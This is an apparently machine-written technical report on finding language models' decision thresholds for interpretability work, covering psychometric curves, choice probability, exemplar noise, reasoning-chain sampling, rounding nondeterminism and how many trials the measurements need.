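# Bringing a Model's Inputs to Its Decision Threshold with Staircases and Interpolation

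## What does it mean for a model to be at its decision threshold?

A model choosing between two options is at its decision threshold when it picks each one half the time. Inputs that bring a model to this point are useful for finding which internal features its decision depends on. A feature is anything measurable inside the network, such as the activity of a single unit or the strength of a pattern across a layer. If the choice varies while the evidence in the input stays the same, and a feature's activity rises and falls with the choice, the decision may depend on that feature. This method comes from neuroscience, and the techniques for finding the threshold come mostly from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how judgements change with physical stimuli.

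### Two patches of noise

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed several vision-language models a picture of two square patches of grey noise, side by side, and asked which had the higher contrast. They started from a base contrast of 0.28 and split a difference Δ, the input level, evenly between the patches, giving the left one a contrast of 0.28 − Δ/2 and the right one 0.28 + Δ/2. The patches have equal contrast at Δ = 0, and the left one has more when Δ is negative. At Δ = +0.10, the right patch has a contrast of 0.33 and the left one 0.23. The levels ran from about −0.40 to +0.40, with most of them close to zero.

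The model answered with one of two letters. M stood for left and V for right on half the trials, and the reverse on the other half, so that a preference for a letter would not be mistaken for a preference for a side. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The logit difference is the logit of the letter that stood for right minus the logit of the letter that stood for left. The model chooses right when the difference is positive and left when it is negative, and is indifferent when it is zero. The further the difference is from zero, the more strongly the model favours its choice.

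One picture gives one logit difference and one choice. To speak of "half the time", an experimenter needs many pictures at the same level, and Kumaran and colleagues got them by drawing fresh noise for each trial while keeping the two contrasts as they were. Such pictures, with the same evidence and different irrelevant details, are exemplars of the level. The share of exemplars on which the model chooses "right", plotted against Δ, is the psychometric function. It is close to 0 at the far left, close to 1 at the far right, and S-shaped in between. A common equation for it is the logistic one:

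$$P(\text{right}\mid\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta-\mu)}}$$

Here μ is the threshold, the level at which the probability is one half. Psychophysicists call it the point of subjective equality, because the observer is then equally likely to choose either patch. The slope β sets how fast the curve rises there. The curve climbs from 25% to 75% "right" over a range of about 2.2/β, so a large β means the observer is undecided only over a narrow range. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a slope of 22.1 and a threshold of +0.010 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model picks the right patch half the time when that patch has slightly more contrast than the left, and its share of "right" choices rises from 25% to 75% between roughly −0.04 and +0.06.

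People produce the same kind of curve. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), participants compared two striped patches and pressed a left or right key to pick the one with more contrast. They were correct on 82.7% of trials, and their share of right-key presses formed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the signed contrast difference.

In this report, "threshold" always means the even split between two options, but other papers use the word differently. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), it is the contrast at which a model answers "yes" half the time when asked whether a pattern is there at all. In *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2*, it is the stimulus strength at which a monkey answers correctly 75% of the time. A monkey at that level is not undecided, because it chooses the correct answer three times as often as the wrong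 one.

### Choice covariation and choice probability

Choice covariation is the relation between a feature's activity and the choice while the evidence in the input stays fixed. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) gave the classic demonstration in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*. They trained four macaques to watch a field of moving dots for two seconds and then look at one of two lights to report which of two opposite directions the dots had moved in. Only some of the dots moved together, and the rest jumped about at random. The input level was the coherence, the share of dots that moved together. During the task, an electrode recorded one neuron in MT, an area of the visual cortex where most neurons fire more for motion in one direction, called the neuron's preferred direction, than for motion in the opposite direction.

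At low coherence, the monkeys gave different answers on different trials at the same coherence level, so Britten and colleagues could group the neuron's firing rates at that level by the monkey's choice. The neuron tended to fire more on trials where the monkey went on to choose the neuron's preferred direction.

They measured the gap between the piles with a quantity they named choice probability, which is the area under the ROC curve between the two distributions. To draw an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, pick a cut-off, find the share of each pile that lies above it, and plot one share against the other. Sliding the cut-off from the highest activity to the lowest traces a curve from corner to corner of a unit square. If the two piles have the same distribution, the curve is the diagonal and the area is 0.5. If every value in one pile exceeds every value in the other, the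 area is 1. It is also the probability that a trial drawn at random from the A pile shows higher activity than one drawn from the B pile, with ties counting half:

$$CP=P(r_A>r_B)+\tfrac12\,P(r_A=r_B)$$

Suppose a unit in a model has activities of 5, 7 and 9 on three trials where the model chose "right", and 4, 6 and 8 on three where it chose "left", all at the same Δ. The unit is more active on the "right" trial in six of the nine possible pairs of a "right" and a "left" trial, so the choice probability is 0.67. A value below 0.5 would mean the unit tends to be more active when the model chooses "left".

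Measured choice probabilities are mostly only modestly above 0.5. In the study by Britten and colleagues, one of the higher values for a single neuron was 0.78, measured when the dots had no net direction. The mean over all 299 neurons was near 0.55, which corresponded to about 7% more firing on trials that ended in the preferred choice, and only about a quarter of the neurons individually differed reliably from 0.5. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* reports a similar average of 0.54 in monkeys judging contrast, for neurons in the thalamus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, on trials where the screen showed no stimulus. An effect this small takes a lot of data to detect, and Britten and colleagues found that the estimate for a single neuron became reliable only with roughly 100 trials of each choice.

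### Why the inputs must be weak, and of one level

Comparing a model's activities between two choices requires trials of both, and collecting 100 of each is impractical with strong inputs. On the curve for Gemma 3 above, the model answers "left" for about 1.5% of pictures at Δ = +0.20, so collecting 100 "left" choices would take about 6,800 pictures, compared with 200 at the threshold. At Δ = +0.40, it answers "left" for fewer than one in 5,000 pictures.

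Pooling levels to get round this makes the comparison worthless, because the input then drives both the feature and the choice. Pooling here means taking "right" choices from pictures where the right patch has clearly more contrast and "left" choices from pictures where the left patch does, which quickly gives many examples of both.

Pooling trials across levels of Δ can make a unit look like a nearly perfect predictor of the decision even if deleting it would change no answer. Suppose such a unit's activity tracks Δ exactly. The model sees equal numbers of pictures at −0.20 and +0.20 and answers correctly on 98% of trials at each level. Within either level the unit's activity is constant, so its choice probability is 0.5, as it should be. After pooling, 98% of the "right" choices come from the +0.20 pictures and 98% of the "left" choices from the −0.20 pictures. If one "right" trial and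 one "left" trial are drawn at random, the unit is more active on the "right" trial 96% of the time and equally active on both in nearly all other cases, so its choice probability is 0.98.

Neuroscientists have separate names for these two sources of variation. Neurons show "signal correlation" when they vary together because the stimulus changes, and "noise correlation" when they vary together over repeats of an identical stimulus (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024, *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*). Choice covariation concerns the second kind of variation, so the sorting by choice has to happen within a level.

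Researchers can still combine levels afterwards. Britten and colleagues first rescaled each firing rate by the mean and standard deviation for its stimulus condition, which removes the differences between levels and keeps the order within each level. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* did much the same with recordings from parietal cortex while monkeys judged their direction of travel. A simpler method is to compute a choice probability at each level and average the results. Neither method helps at a level where the monkey or the model gives only one answer.

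Inputs at the same level can still differ in other ways. Two dot displays with the same coherence place their dots differently, and one may by chance contain slightly more rightward motion, which could push the neuron's response and the monkey's choice the same way. Britten and colleagues checked for this by showing some of the monkeys the same dots on every trial, and choice probabilities did not change detectably. A later analysis, *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, found that these chance differences did contribute in the first second of viewing but not in the next. The concern is therefore real, though the effect appears small in monkeys. It matters more for noise patches and language models, where the details of the input may be the only thing that varies.

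### Covariation does not prove causation

Britten and colleagues leaned towards a causal reading, in which the neurons feed the decision and chance variation in their firing influences it. Two findings supported this reading. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the neuron's response and stayed constant, whereas a signal fed back from the decision should build up gradually. The positive relation also disappeared when they moved the dots out of the part of the visual field that the neuron responds to.

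A neuron can nevertheless have a high choice probability without contributing anything. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, works this out for a simple decision model that adds up the activities of many neurons, each with a weight, and picks option A if the sum exceeds a cut-off. When the two choices are equally frequent, the choice probability of neuron *i* is approximately

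$$CP_i\approx\frac12+\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,\rho_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

where r_j is the activity of neuron *j* and w_j its weight, σ_i is the standard deviation of neuron *i*'s activity, and σ_sum is that of the weighted sum, all at a fixed stimulus. The quantity ρ_i is the correlation between the neuron and the weighted sum that settles the choice, and √2/π is about 0.45. The typical value of 0.55 in MT therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11. The neuron's own weight enters the formula only as one term among many. Take a neuron with a weight of zero whose activity has a correlation of 0.5 with the single neuron that the decision does use. Its choice probability is about 0.73, and silencing it would change nothing.

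Signals can also travel from the areas that form a decision back to sensory areas, so a sensory neuron's activity can reflect the choice without having influenced it. *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT* cites several experiments that support this feedback account. The two accounts can both be right, and the analysis of dot displays mentioned above attributes part of the choice probability in MT to each.

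Choice covariation is easier to interpret in most language models than in the brain in one respect, because activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a single token. A feature in an early layer therefore cannot reflect a choice that a later layer makes about that token. A model that writes out its reasoning first lacks this advantage, since it reads its own earlier text. Correlations between features are as much of a problem as correlations between neurons. For neurons, *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* treats choice-related firing as circumstantial evidence and suggests activating the neuron to see whether choices change. This experiment is far easier in a network, where a researcher can set a feature to any value and run the model again. Choice covariation is best used to decide which features to test this way.

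### The threshold is not the midpoint

A biased model is not undecided when the evidence is balanced, so giving the two patches equal contrast does not bring it to its threshold. Gemma 4 12B, a newer Google model, has a threshold of −0.043 on the contrast task. This shift is small, but the model's curve is steep, and by the fit that Kumaran and colleagues report, it would choose "right" on about 92% of pictures in which the patches have equal contrast. The model still answers 95.5% of all trials correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out a strong bias. The effect of a given shift depends on the slope. Gemma 3 has a flatter curve and a threshold of +0.010, and it chooses "right" about 45% of the time when the contrasts are equal, which is close to even. Qwen 2.5 7B, from Alibaba, also shows a strong bias when it compares the sizes of two circles.

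Many questions have no objective midpoint to start from. Kumaran and colleagues also asked models whether a shape was more angular or more round, using a series that ran from a square at 0 to a circle at 1. Qwen's threshold was 0.73 and Gemma 3's was 0.38. Qwen therefore classifies the shape halfway along the series as angular, while Gemma 3 classifies it as round, and it is not a borderline case for either model.

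Bringing inputs to a model's threshold therefore takes two steps. The first is to make a graded series of inputs that leads from one answer to the other. This is trivial for noise patches, since Δ is a parameter used to generate the picture, but a photograph or a written prompt has no such parameter. The second is to find the point on the series where this particular model's choices split evenly, preferably without running it thousands of times.

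## If a model is deterministic, what varies from one trial to the next?

A monkey that sees exactly the same moving dots twice may report "left" once and "right" once, because its neurons respond a little differently each time. A language model lacks this noise, so running it twice on the same picture under the same conditions produces the same activations and logits. Measuring choice covariation requires something to change from trial to trial while the evidence stays fixed, and with a model the researcher has to supply that change.

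### Sampling the answer repeatedly

The easiest way to get different answers from one input is to sample them. Chat systems usually convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function and then draw the next token at random. With two possible answers and the standard sampling setting, the probability of option A is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-LD}}$$

where LD is the logit difference. A picture with a logit difference of zero yields A on about half the draws, so it seems to sit at the threshold.

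These draws are useless for measuring choice covariation, because the randomness enters after the model has computed its logits. If a unit has an activity of 7 on this picture, it has that activity on every draw, whether the answer is "right" or "left". All pairs of trials tie, so the unit's choice probability is exactly 0.5. The same holds for every other unit, including those the decision depends on entirely. If the model goes on writing after the draw, it reads its own answer and its activations do differ, but those differences are effects of the choice.

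Sampling can still produce a convincing psychometric function. Even if a series has only one picture at each level, an experimenter can draw many answers to each picture from the softmax probabilities, as one study of the duck-rabbit figure did to simulate responses. The share of A answers rises smoothly along the series and crosses one half where the logit difference is zero. The curve looks like one measured from a monkey, but the activations at each level are identical for both choices because every answer comes from the same picture.

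### Exemplars as a source of noise

The solution that Kumaran and colleagues adopted was to show many exemplars of each level and take the answer with the higher logit every time. A simple model shows how this produces a psychometric function. Let x be the input level and μ the threshold, and suppose that the irrelevant details of each exemplar shift the logit difference by a random amount ε:

$$LD=k(x-\mu)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

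The constant k is the number of logits that one unit of evidence adds, and σ is the spread of the exemplar noise. The model chooses A when LD is positive, so the share of exemplars that yield A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k(x-\mu)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that looks almost the same as the logistic one. It rises from 25% to 75% over a range of about 1.35σ/k. As σ shrinks, the curve becomes steeper. At σ = 0 it is a step: every exemplar below μ yields B and every exemplar above μ yields A. A researcher could still locate the step, but no level would offer trials of both choices to compare.

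Much of σ in an animal comes from the nervous system, but in a deterministic model all of it comes from the details that the experimenter varies. The slope of the model's psychometric function is therefore partly a property of the experiment. In the size task used by Kumaran and colleagues, for example, the model saw two dark circles, one above the other, and had to say whether the one ABOVE or BELOW was larger. The level was the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the lower radius to the upper. The only irrelevant detail that varied was each circle's position, which the program shifted at random by up to 6 pixels in each direction.

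Qwen 2.5 7B had a threshold of about +0.080 on this task, so the lower circle needed a radius nearly 6% larger than the upper one before Qwen chose it half the time. At the objective boundary, where the circles are the same size, the fitted curve predicts "below" on only about 12.5% of trials. The curve rose from 25% to 75% over a range of 0.090, whereas a deterministic model would have produced a step if the circles had been fixed in place. By the formula above, that range gives a σ/k of about 0.067, so moving the circles by a few pixels affected Qwen's judgement about as much as changing the ratio of their radii by 5%.

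### One undecided input and an evenly split family

A model can be "at 50%" in two ways. A single input can have a logit difference of zero, which gives each answer a softmax probability of one half. Alternatively, a family of exemplars can be at a level where half of them yield A. A family can split evenly even if the model strongly favours one answer or the other on nearly every member.

The contrast task shows how much they can differ. Qwen and Gemma 3 12B have similar psychometric functions on it, with ranges from 25% to 75% of 0.088 and 0.099, but their logits are on very different scales. On correct trials, the size of the logit difference grew by about 8 logits per unit of contrast difference in Qwen and by about 49 in Gemma 3. Using these slopes as rough values for k, the exemplar noise σ is about 0.5 logits for Qwen and 3.6 for Gemma 3. For the median picture at each model's threshold,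 the favoured answer would then have a softmax probability of about 59% in Qwen and 92% in Gemma 3. Gemma 3 would therefore clearly favour one answer on most of the pictures, even though its choices split evenly across the family.

For choice covariation with exemplars, the researcher should adjust the level for the family as a whole and leave the exemplar noise unchanged. The method relies on differences between exemplars, whose features move some clearly towards A and others clearly towards B. Adjusting each exemplar separately until its logit difference is zero, or keeping only exemplars where it is already close to zero, would remove those differences. Separate adjustment would also give the exemplars different levels, each chosen to cancel the effect of that exemplar's details.

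The answer should therefore be the option with the higher logit, not a random draw. Drawing from the softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number with a standard deviation of about 1.8 to the logit difference and choosing by the sign of the sum. The random number is unrelated to any feature. If σ is 0.5, as estimated for Qwen, the correlation between the logit difference and the sum falls to about 0.28, and choice probabilities move towards 0.5 by roughly the same factor. If σ is 3.6, the correlation stays near 0.9.

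### Does the logit difference behave like noisy evidence?

In the small model, the logit difference is evidence plus noise. Kumaran and colleagues tested this description using statistical decision confidence, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, an observer has a noisy internal measure of the evidence. The measure's sign determines the choice, and its distance from zero determines how likely the choice is to be correct. If the logit difference is a readout of such a measure, it should show four signatures.

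1. The share of A choices rises with the level, which gives a psychometric function.
2. The average logit difference rises with the level too, from negative to positive.
3. Among trials of equal strength, meaning equal distance from the objective boundary, answers with a larger logit difference in either direction are more often correct.
4. As strength increases, the size of the logit difference grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors. Plotted together, the two lines look like an X folded in half, so Kumaran and colleagues call this the folded-X.

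The small model yields all four when it has no bias (μ = 0) and its noise is not zero. For the third signature, suppose that levels +x and −x are equally common, with x positive. The probability that an answer is correct, given the size of its logit difference, is then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid |LD|)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2kx|LD|/\sigma^2}}$$

which rises with |LD|. The folded-X is less intuitive. Errors on strong evidence occur only when the noise outweighs the evidence, and it rarely does so by much. When kx is 0, σ and 2σ, the average size of the logit difference on correct trials is 0.80σ, 1.29σ and 2.06σ. On errors it is 0.80σ, 0.53σ and 0.37σ.

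Kumaran and colleagues ran Qwen on the contrast and size tasks and on the angular-or-round shape task, where the side length varied by up to 6% and the position by up to 6 pixels. They also included a memory task in which Qwen had to say which of two cities has more people, with 50,000 pairs of cities. Its level was the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two populations. Qwen showed all four signatures in every task:

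| Task | Threshold | Range from 25% to 75% | Factor by which one extra logit multiplies the odds of being correct, at similar strength | Slope on correct trials minus slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | +0.019 | 0.088 | about 60 | 9.2 |
| Size | +0.080 | 0.090 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Shape, measured from Qwen's own boundary | +0.004 | 0.021 | 7.2 | 39.1 |
| City populations | −0.79 | about 2.4 | 1.36 | 0.45 |

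In the contrast task, for instance, the size of the logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of strength on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. The values in the last two columns depend on each task's units and logit scale, so they can't be compared across rows.

A response bias can produce the last two signatures without any exemplar noise, which weakens the evidence from the size task. If the small model has σ = 0 and a threshold of +0.08, it answers "above" for circles at both −0.05 and +0.05. The logit difference is −0.13k at −0.05, where the answer is correct, and −0.03k at +0.05, where it is wrong. The correct answer has the larger logit difference even though exemplars of the same level do not differ at all. Errors occur only between 0 and +0.08, and the logit difference shrinks across that range, which also produces a folded-X. Kumaran and colleagues grouped trials by strength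 regardless of sign, so some of Qwen's result on the size task may come from its bias. For Gemma 3, which has a similar bias on this task, they repeated the analysis of the third signature relative to the model's own threshold, and the relation held. The shape task is better evidence because its levels start from each model's own boundary, and so is the contrast task because Qwen's bias there is small.

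The results mostly carried over to other models. Gemma 3 showed the signatures in the three visual tasks, except that its logit difference on errors in the contrast task stayed flat as strength increased. Gemma 4 12B showed all the signatures for contrast and shape. Kumaran and colleagues left out the size task for this model because bias dominated its answers and it was correct on only 50.9% of trials.

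A further experiment with Qwen suggests that differences between exemplars affect what a model does next. After each contrast judgement, Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen the picture and its answer again, and told it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and those it kept were correct 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all answers. Among pictures of similar strength, it was more likely to withhold answers with a small logit difference.

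Of these tasks, the city task is the closest to the written questions people usually ask language models, and its exemplar noise is very large. Qwen was correct on only 61.8% of pairs, and the slope of its curve implies noise equivalent to multiplying the population ratio by about 3.5. Much of this noise is probably information that the model treats as evidence, such as how well it remembers each city, so two pairs with the same population ratio may not give it equal evidence. The signatures nevertheless held for Gemma 3 as well. Differences in strength within each strength group do not seem to explain them, because adding the exact ratio to Gemma 3's analysis barely changed the effect of the logit difference, from 0.1218 to 0.1214.

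### Blurred scenes

The full pattern did not appear in a more complex visual task. Kumaran and colleagues took pictures from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and blurred them to make the task harder. They asked Qwen and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 whether two groups had the same number of objects, or whether a certain object was present. The models were correct on 72% to 76% of trials.

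Kumaran and colleagues still found the third signature. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well blur and the logit difference separate correct answers from errors, and adding the logit difference to blur increased the area by between 0.029 and 0.072. They did not find the folded-X. The logit difference grew on correct trials as the pictures became sharper, but on errors it stayed roughly flat in three of the four analyses and rose slightly for Qwen on the counting questions.

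Kumaran and colleagues do not treat this as a failure of the theory, because blur differs in kind from contrast difference. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it has no signed level running from "no" to "yes". Nobody knows how a given amount of blur changes the evidence inside the model, either. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves the theory with no testable prediction about the folded-X here. For titration, this means that making an input harder does not necessarily balance the evidence between the two answers. Qwen had a strong bias towards answering "yes" in these tasks, so Kumaran and colleagues had to restrict their analysis of it to questions where "yes" was correct.

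### What exemplars allow, and noise added inside the network

With exemplars, a researcher can compute choice covariation for any feature, in any layer, that responds to the details that vary. The correlations between features then come from the pictures. For example, if a model tends to judge larger shapes as rounder, any feature that responds to size would covary with the answer "round" in the shape task, whether or not the decision uses that feature. The contrast task has a similar problem because the two answer letters swap meanings between trials. If a model is biased toward the letter M, it chooses "right" more often when M stands for "right", so a feature that only encodes the instruction will covary with the choice. The researcher can avoid this by analysing the two letter assignments separately.

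Determinism helps when the researcher then tests a feature by changing it, because any change in the logit difference must come from that feature. In a monkey, by contrast, other neurons will also have changed by the next trial.

A researcher can also create variation by keeping the input fixed and adding random numbers to the activations in one layer. Similar variation arises by itself in simulated networks of spiking neurons. In *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026), such a network judged moving dots and had two stable states, one for each decision. When few dots moved together, its activity drifted along the boundary between the two states until random fluctuations tipped it into one of them. Standard language models have no such fluctuations, but dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero and is normally used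 only in training, would create them if left on.

The main attraction is that the researcher decides how the noise in different features is correlated. In Haefner's formula for choice probability, given earlier, a feature can covary with the choice merely because it is correlated with features that matter. If the added noise is independent for each feature, all those correlations are zero in that layer, and the formula reduces to

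$$\rho_i=\frac{w_i\,\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}$$

A feature the decision does not use then has a choice probability of 0.5. The comparison amounts to a randomised experiment on all the layer's features at once. The formula assumes that the decision is a weighted sum of the features, which is a fair approximation in a deep network only if the noise is small. Features in later layers will again be correlated, and features in earlier layers will not vary at all.

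Each feature's effect is tiny, however. If 1,000 features contribute equally, each has a correlation of about 0.03 with the sum and a choice probability of about 0.514. A researcher would need roughly 3,400 trials of each choice for the estimate to lie two standard errors above 0.5. Larger noise does not help, because it increases σ_i and σ_sum alike, and it may push the network into states that no real input produces. A single input with a logit difference near zero is the best starting point because it needs the least noise to tip the choice either way.

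### Reasoning text sampled before the answer

Sampling the text before the answer adds usable variation, which sampling only the answer does not. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next. Two runs on the same question have identical activations until the first token at which they differ. After that they diverge, so both the activations and the logit difference can differ when the model answers. This allows choice covariation for a single question, without exemplars.

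By the end of the chain, though, the text has often stated the answer, and the logit difference is then large regardless of the question. To get a graded value from Gemini Flash 3, Kumaran and colleagues cut each chain at 90% of its length and asked the model to answer from what it had written so far. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy after the full chain. On the contrast task, it showed a very steep psychometric function (slope 119.8, threshold +0.014) and a clear folded-X. Each trial also had its own noise patches, so these results do not separate the effect of the picture from that of the reasoning text. A researcher could separate them by sampling many chains for one picture.

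Even then, the covariation can be trivial. If a chain of reasoning contains the words "the right patch looks stronger", features that register those words will covary with the answer "right" without playing any role in judging contrast. Activity from before the text commits to an answer is more useful. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes one way to look for such activity, in a trained recurrent agent that watched moving dots. A classifier learned to predict the agent's choices from its activity at the moment of response, and was then applied to the activity at every other moment. A researcher could apply a similar classifier to each token in a chain of reasoning.

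### Differences in rounding

Commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting at which the system always picks the token with the highest logit. Users may therefore doubt that models are deterministic. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 temperature-zero runs of a large Qwen model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

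The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are sending requests. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines dispute this for the computations in a language model, because they repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got the same result each time. When they used software that keeps the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical too.

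Rounding changes an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 0.01 percentage points in another. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model alone and in batches of 32. The change in the gap between the top two logits had a standard deviation of 0.084 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.011 in the more precise float16, and 0.00001 in 32-bit numbers. In a float16 test of 32,640 predictions, the top token changed 62 times, always where the gap had been below 0.05. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

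These differences are too small and too few for a researcher to use as a source of noise. The bfloat16 figure is about a sixth of the exemplar noise estimated above for the larger Qwen model on the contrast task. More importantly, the differences do not form a continuous spread. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that about half of the changes were exactly zero in the 16-bit formats, and that batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. They conclude that the computation follows one of a few fixed paths. A thousand repeats of an input may therefore produce only a handful of distinct sets of activations, but estimating choice probability takes about a hundred independent trials of each choice.

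Rounding is mainly a nuisance near the threshold, where it can change the model's answer. An input with a logit difference of 0.02 may yield A when a researcher runs it alone and B when it runs in a batch. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses this sensitivity to detect changes to a model. Rounding hardly matters for a family of exemplars, because it affects only the few with tiny logit differences, but it can change the answer to a single input tuned to a logit difference of zero. Running the model in 32-bit numbers makes the problem negligible, and keeping the hardware, batch size and input length fixed makes the answers repeatable.

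## How close to an even split do the choices have to be?

Titration rarely ends at exactly 50%, but any split between about 30% and 70% is close enough. If the model chooses "right" on 60% of the exemplars at the current level, for example, a researcher can stop adjusting the level and start measuring choice covariation. At the edges of that range, the measurement takes only 11% more trials than it would at an even split.

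### The cost in trials

This result follows from Haefner's model, which picks A when a sum of activities with weights w exceeds a cut-off. At a fixed input level, the activities follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix C. If p is the share of trials on which the model picks A, and the sum is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off lies at −z, where z = Φ⁻¹(p). The average of the sum is φ(z)/p on trials above the cut-off and −φ(z)/(1 − p) on trials below it, where φ is the standard normal density. These averages differ by φ(z)/[p(1 − p)].

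At an even split, the averages are +0.80 and −0.80, a gap of 1.60. If the model picks A on 90% of trials, the averages are +0.20 and −1.75, a gap of 1.95. The gap widens because the model makes the rare choice only when the sum is unusually low.

A single unit shows this gap in proportion to its correlation ρ_i with the sum. The difference between its mean activity on A trials and on B trials is

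$$\Delta_i=\rho_i\,\sigma_i\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{p(1-p)}$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the unit's activity. The sampling error of this difference also grows as the split becomes uneven, because one of the two means rests on fewer trials. With N trials in total, the standard error is approximately

$$SE_i\approx\sigma_i\sqrt{\frac1{pN}+\frac1{(1-p)N}}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

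For the difference to be k standard errors from zero, the researcher needs

$$N=\frac{k^2}{\rho_i^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}$$

trials. Only the second factor depends on the split, and it equals π/2 when p is 0.5. The table gives each quantity relative to its value at an even split.

| Share of the more common choice | Difference between the two means | Standard error with the same N | Trials needed |
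|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 70% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| 99% | 1.69 | 5.03 | 8.87 |

The last column also holds for choice probability. Its distance from 0.5 grows by the same factor as the difference between the means, and its standard error is about 1/√(12Np(1 − p)), according to Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner's *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (2021).

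The column can be converted into numbers of model calls. For a unit with a choice probability of 0.55, the typical value in area MT, a conventional 5% significance test requires about 1,000 trials at an even split, 1,110 at 70% and 1,860 at 90% to have an 80% chance of detecting the unit. A researcher who tests thousands of features needs a stricter criterion, which raises the number of trials by the same factor at every split.

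### How much titration is worth doing

When the proportion p of choices for one option is near 50%, the experiment needs roughly 1 + 2.3(p − 0.5)² times as many trials as it would at an even split, so the number of extra trials grows with the square of the distance from 50%. If the experiment needs 1,000 trials at an even split, moving from 60% to 50% saves about 24 trials, so it isn't worth making more than 24 further model calls for titration. Moving from 90% to 50% saves about 860, which justifies a lot of titration.

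Checking the split also takes few exemplars. If a model picks A on 25 of 50, its true share of A choices probably lies between 36% and 64%, and at either end of that range an experiment needs only 5% more exemplars than the minimum.

The steeper the curve, the more precisely the level must be set. On Gemma 3's contrast curve, the 30–70% range runs from about −0.03 to +0.05. To stay in this range, the family's average logit difference must be within about half the exemplar noise σ of zero. By the earlier estimates of σ, that is 1.9 logits for Gemma 3 but only 0.26 for Qwen.

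Some of the biased models described earlier would have been usable without titration. Gemma 4 chooses "right" on 92% of pictures with equal contrast, so an experiment using those pictures would need about 2.1 times the minimum number of trials. Qwen chooses "below" on 12.5% of trials when the two circles are the same size, which makes the factor about 1.6. In the angular-or-round task, however, the shape halfway between square and circle is so far from Qwen's threshold, about eleven times the 25–75% range, that Qwen would practically never call it round.

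The earlier comparison between 6,800 pictures at Δ = +0.20 and 200 at the threshold was based on collecting 100 "left" choices at each. The formula shows that fewer than 100 are enough at +0.20, because the two means lie further apart and the "right" mean is very precise. About 1,300 pictures at +0.20 would match the power of 200 at the threshold, if the model's assumptions hold so far from an even split.

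### Where the assumptions fail

The standard error above assumes that a unit's activity has the same spread within each pile as across all trials. This is accurate when activity and choice covary weakly, but not for a unit that nearly determines the choice, though such a unit is easy to detect anyway. In simulations by Haefner, the error of the approximation for choice probability itself stayed below 0.5% for splits up to 90%.

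Very uneven splits depend on the tail of the distribution, where the assumption of normality is least safe. Lapses, which are choices unrelated to the input level, are especially harmful there. Suppose a model guesses at random on 2% of trials and would otherwise pick A on 99%. About half of its B choices are then guesses, and these dilute the difference the researcher is trying to measure. At an even split, guesses would make up only 2% of the A choices and 2% of the B choices.

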